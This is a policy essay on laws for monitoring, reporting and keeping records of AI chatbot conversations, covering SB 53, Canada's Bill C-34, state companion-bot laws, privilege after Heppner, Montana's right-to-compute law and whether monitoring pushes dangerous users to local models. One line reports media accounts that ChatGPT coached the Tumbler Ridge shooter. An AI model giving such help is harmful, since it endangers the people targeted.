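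California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", generally within 15 days. The definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and cases where developers lose control of a model, so a provider that stops a user halfway through planning an attack usually doesn't have to report it.

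De Mello Barreto himself raises the main objection to reporting duties, which is that they reward companies for not looking. A company that searches pays for the search and risks a penalty if it mishandles what it finds. It can avoid both by not searching, and zero data retention or a sealed machine gives it a respectable reason not to search.

Companies that store photos have responded differently to the duty to report abuse images they find. Google and Meta search for them anyway, because they also have reputations to protect and lawsuits to fear. Apple doesn't search iCloud Photos. A reporting duty probably wouldn't stop the big chatbot companies from monitoring, but it might encourage a new one to choose a design that prevents it from seeing misuse. Ordering companies to search would prevent that, but it would raise the Fourth Amendment problem with compulsory searches. A milder remedy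 would be to make each provider publish what it checks for and how often it finds it, so that a company couldn't hide a decision not to look.

Any reporting duty also has to define misuse. An abuse image is usually recognisable, but it is hard to tell whether the security consultant's twenty questions about software flaws are misuse or legitimate work. If the law punished missed reports but not mistaken ones, a cautious provider would report her. The duty would also do nothing about local deployment.

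### Keeping records, as banks do

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above certain amounts. Bankers, a customer and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged it, and in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three.

The Court reasoned that making a bank keep a record isn't a search, because the Act gave officials no access to the record without legal process such as a subpoena. It also regarded banks as parties to their customers' transactions, with their own reasons to track them. The reports covered specific categories, such as domestic cash transactions over $10,000, and had a clear connection to crimes like tax evasion.

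De Mello Barreto thinks a law on AI records could work the same way. It would cover particular high-risk patterns, require legal process before officials could see anything, and serve only to prevent catastrophic misuse. He adds that police shouldn't be able to use the records for lesser offences they come across, and that an independent board could check whether the monitoring was expanding.

Part of the reasoning in *Shultz* applies easily to chatbots, because a provider is a party to the conversation much as a bank is a party to a payment. But a cheque shows only that someone paid a clinic, while a prompt may show what she feared the doctor would find. De Mello Barreto argues that after *Carpenter*, the phone location case, courts may demand stronger safeguards for such revealing prompts than they did for bank records, and may reject blanket recordkeeping. Even in 1974, Justice Lewis Powell,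 whose vote the majority needed, warned that financial transactions "can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs".

The later history of bank records is a better reason for caution. Two years after *Shultz*, the Court held in *Miller* that customers had no constitutional protection for records the Act required their banks to keep. Congress restored some protection in 1978, but in 1992 it let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A law on chat logs should therefore include a warrant requirement, since judges may not add one later.

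De Mello Barreto presents recordkeeping as an option for policymakers and does not draft a bill. For hosted models, a broad requirement would make something like Anthropic's 30-day rule compulsory and end zero data retention, unless the law let customers hold the records themselves. Software could then compare the consultant's questions over two weeks, but the records would also reveal her client's weaknesses to anyone who later obtained a court order. A duty to keep only exchanges that software had flagged as catastrophic risks would be much easier to defend, but it would miss most attacks split into harmless pieces.

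Using AI on one's own computer is like keeping cash at home. The Bank Secrecy Act doesn't require people to record how they spend that cash, but it does require banks to report large cash deposits. Similarly, a DNA supplier or the owner of a mail server may notice a crime that someone planned on her own computer.

### Warning the police in Canada

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill covers large chatbot services as well as social media. The text before Parliament would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

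The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's old rule, which required credible and imminent planning, and the bill doesn't mention imminence. But because these are guidelines, the bill as introduced wouldn't require a company to call the police.

Other parts of the bill are binding:

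- If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, to self-harm, or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available.
- The company must tell the Commission what criteria it uses, if any, for notifying the police, how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

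The reporting requirement is the best part of the bill. It would give a regulator figures that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published, and it would not expose any user. The bill's existing rule for social media plans keeps out personal information, and a similar limit would suit chatbots.

The strongest criticism is that a chatbot can't interrupt every threatening conversation unless software examines all conversations. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes this argument in a commentary for The Epoch Times. He expects companies to report doubtful cases to the police rather than risk fines of up to 3% of their global revenue.

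Under section 12 of the bill, companies don't have to search proactively for harmful content. That may be compatible with the duty to interrupt, since a chatbot has to process each message anyway. But Neilson is right that, in practice, the duty requires automated checks on everyone. His prediction about excessive reports is less certain, because the bill sets no explicit penalty for ignoring the guidelines. A cautious company may still treat them as rules.

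The bill also gives conversations with chatbots less privacy than messages between people. It exempts private messages on social media from a company's duties, but not conversations with a chatbot. If the consultant sent her questions to a colleague in a private message on social media, those duties wouldn't apply.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the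 autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it wasn't clear whether he meant C-34 or a separate law.

The bill is still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that only one day of public testimony remains and members will turn to amendments in the new year. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, says he is open to changes, and the government's majority lets it decide which ones pass. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's legal analysis, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

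C-34 would apply to chatbot services above a user threshold that the government will set, and to smaller ones it designates as dangerous. The bill wouldn't cover someone running GLM-5.3 on her own computer.

### American duties to intervene

American states have so far concentrated on getting help to users in crisis. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve laws they studied require providers to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Several extend this to violence against others, and Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for repeated or severe warning signs. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

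A California bill went further by proposing that providers of "companion" chatbots, which the committee reviewing it thinks can include ChatGPT, monitor conversations for credible signs that users intend to harm themselves or others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses the version that legislators considered in April. After the first sign, the provider would have to give the user a warning and a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop the conversation until an employee had read the messages and decided what to do, which could include notifying the authorities. A mental health charity sponsored the bill, and a broadband industry group opposed its definition of a companion chatbot as too broad.

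Human review would be a large undertaking. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Only some of them live in California, and fewer would set off a second warning within three days. But someone in distress could lose access to the conversation at night and wait hours for a reviewer to read it.

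In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) proposes using negligence law. Following the *Tarasoff* case, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens, and 17 more permit them to. Lior would impose a narrow version of this duty on AI companies once their systems have flagged a conversation. She cites a lawsuit against Google over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

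Lior acknowledges that violence is hard to predict, that there may be no identifiable victim, and that a broad duty could tempt companies to stop monitoring, though she expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness. She also suggests that a duty to warn is easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists because norms of confidentiality are weaker for software. This is her least convincing point. Chats have weak legal protection partly because the law hasn't caught up with what people type into them, and that gap doesn't justify protecting them less.

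*Between 988 and 911*, a proposal from NYU's Center on Tech Policy, looks more workable. It recommends that providers adopt, disclose and follow a policy on violent threats, but would not impose a general duty to monitor. A person would review each case before any referral, and referrals would cover only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Providers could use their own judgement about less clear cases.

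Voluntary reports can already meet that standard. In Palm Beach County, Florida, OpenAI contacted the FBI after a user repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), police found he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

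A state can't add exceptions to the Stored Communications Act, a federal law, so it could make such reports compulsory only where the Act already allows them. The Act's emergency exception would cover a duty to report real emergencies, but Congress would have to pass a law to require reports of every suspicion.

### Making AI conversations confidential

On a podcast in July 2025, Sam Altman called it "very screwed up" that a court could make OpenAI hand over a user's most sensitive chats. He wants such chats to be protected by a privilege, a rule that keeps certain communications out of legal proceedings even when they are relevant.

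Lawyers use chat logs in court cases. In a lawsuit over social media addiction, the companies' lawyers obtained a teenager's ChatGPT history, in which he had asked, among other things, what his father meant by a remark about a settlement. TechSpot, citing a Washington Post review, reports that chats appeared in 12 public court cases over two years, and many more probably never became public.

American judges have so far given users limited help. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work on his defence after he learned he was under investigation. FBI agents found 31 of the resulting documents when they searched his home. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. Judge Jed Rakoff gave three reasons why the privilege between lawyers and clients didn't apply:

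1. Claude isn't a lawyer, and every recognised privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people.
2. The chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators.
3. Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice from it, since his lawyers hadn't told him to and Claude says it can't give any.

Rakoff added that Heppner gave up the privilege for anything his lawyers had told him once he typed it into Claude. The separate "work product" rule, which protects preparation for a trial, didn't help him either, because he had acted on his own and not for his lawyers.

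A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan had reached a different result, protecting the ChatGPT use of a plaintiff who was representing herself. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the federal rules for civil cases protect material that a party prepares for trial, with or without a lawyer. Still, the rulings have the odd result that a person without a lawyer may get more protection than a person who has hired one.

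Commentators disagree about *Heppner*. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and warn that under its logic, a defendant could lose the privilege by using an AI translator. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's treatment of the privilege. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says he left several questions open, including what happens when a lawyer directs the client to use the tool, or when the tool isn't public or has a stricter privacy policy. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns, however, that the reasoning extends to some business services that let employees who aren't lawyers ask legal questions.

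Running the model locally would have removed only the second of Rakoff's reasons. GLM-5.3 isn't a lawyer either, and the FBI would have found the documents in the same house. But Heppner would have had a much better argument that he had kept his lawyers' advice confidential, because he wouldn't have shared it with another company.

A new privilege for AI chats would need careful limits. It wouldn't stop OpenAI from scanning prompts, because a privilege governs what courts may use. Existing privileges also don't cover a client who asks a lawyer for help with a crime. Many people are suing OpenAI, which Altman runs, and a broad privilege could keep chats out of lawsuits in which they are the main evidence against the company. The privilege should belong to the user, so that she or her family can waive it.

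A warrant requirement would provide much of the same protection with fewer side effects. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from an American privacy group, would bar companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant. This rule wouldn't have helped Heppner, because the FBI had a warrant, or the teenager, because the opponents in that case were companies. But it would protect the consultant from a police officer who was just curious about her questions.

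### A right to compute

Montana's governor signed the first American "right to compute" law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the state to restrict people's private ownership or lawful use of computing tools only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The law defines these tools to include hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography.

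The test is close to the strictest one American courts apply, and a government fails it if a less restrictive method would work. The qualifying interests listed in the Act include preventing fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The list isn't complete, so a court could add preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons. The original bill required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but legislators changed it to require a risk management policy instead.

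A Montana law that made every computer scan its owner's prompts would probably fail this test, because police can get a warrant and potential victims can protect themselves. The Act therefore gives the consultant strong protection if she runs GLM-5.3 at home in Montana for lawful purposes. It does little for her as a customer of a hosted model, because it binds only state and local government. Anthropic and OpenAI can still monitor her, and the Act does not limit Congress.

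Supporters see the law as a defence against governments that want to control private computers. Its preamble acknowledges that technology leaders have warned of high risks to public safety from powerful computing. The preamble bases the right on property and free expression and doesn't mention privacy. That is an awkward basis for anyone worried about monitoring, because property rights protect a provider's servers as well as a person's laptop. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio introduced similar proposals in 2025, and New Hampshire's was an amendment to the state constitution.

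### Whether strict monitoring drives dangerous users away

Almost every proposal to monitor hosted models faces the objection that the most dangerous users will switch to models they run locally. If so, stricter laws would catch careless people and expose innocent people to monitoring, but miss the most dangerous users.

Serious criminals sometimes move in this way. In March 2021 police shut down much of Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers. Over the next three months, active users of Anom, a rival service secretly run by the FBI, roughly tripled to about 9,000. The traffickers had looked for another convenient service instead of building their own, which suggests many people who leave one chatbot will go to another hosted model before they buy a powerful computer.

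The evidence from cases involving AI is mixed. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, she opened another ChatGPT account. Suspected state hackers used Claude even though Anthropic openly says it monitors for misuse. These examples can't settle the question, because providers discover only the people who stay. Microsoft and a charity that tests AI models with puzzles were among the customers known to have refused Anthropic's 30-day rule, and neither is a likely attacker.

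Even if dangerous users do leave, stricter monitoring may still reduce harm, because they have to use a worse model. Suppose light monitoring stops a share *r* of dangerous users. Strict monitoring stops a larger share *s* of those who stay but drives a share *m* to local models, where each does *k* times as much harm as an undetected user of a hosted one. Strict monitoring reduces the total harm if

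(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*) + *mk* < 1 − *r*

As a hypothetical example, suppose light monitoring stops 20% of misuse and strict monitoring stops 50%. If local models are just as useful to a criminal (*k* = 1), strict monitoring is better only if fewer than 60% of dangerous users leave for local models. If local models are 10% less useful, the limit rises to 75%. If they are more than 20% less useful, strict monitoring is better even if everyone leaves. The choice between light and strict monitoring can therefore depend heavily on the capability gap.

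The gap varies by crime. In hacking, open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by about half a year, so a law that drove hackers to local models could give defenders a few months to fix flaws first. This head start is temporary for any one ability, but each better hosted model brings a new one, as long as the gap lasts. For someone planning a shooting, the gap hardly matters, because a small model on a laptop can discuss it about as well as a large one. A small model with its safeguards removed could even be more useful than a hosted model that refuses, which would make *k* greater than one. The case for strict monitoring is therefore stronger for advanced hacking than for violent conversations, although violence has inspired more of the recent bills.

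A law that covers all hosted providers would also work better than one company's policy, because fewer users could easily switch to an unmonitored service. Canada's user threshold weakens this advantage if small services can offer capable open-weight models without the same duties.

Better evidence would have to follow the same kind of user from hosted models to local ones. A fall in flagged prompts or a rise in downloads after a new rule isn't enough, since most people who download a model have done nothing wrong. Police could record which models they find on suspects' computers, whether the suspects had used a hosted model before, and when they stopped. Comparing those dates with changes in monitoring would show whether the rules had led them to stop, and comparing what the suspects managed to do would give a rough idea of *k*.
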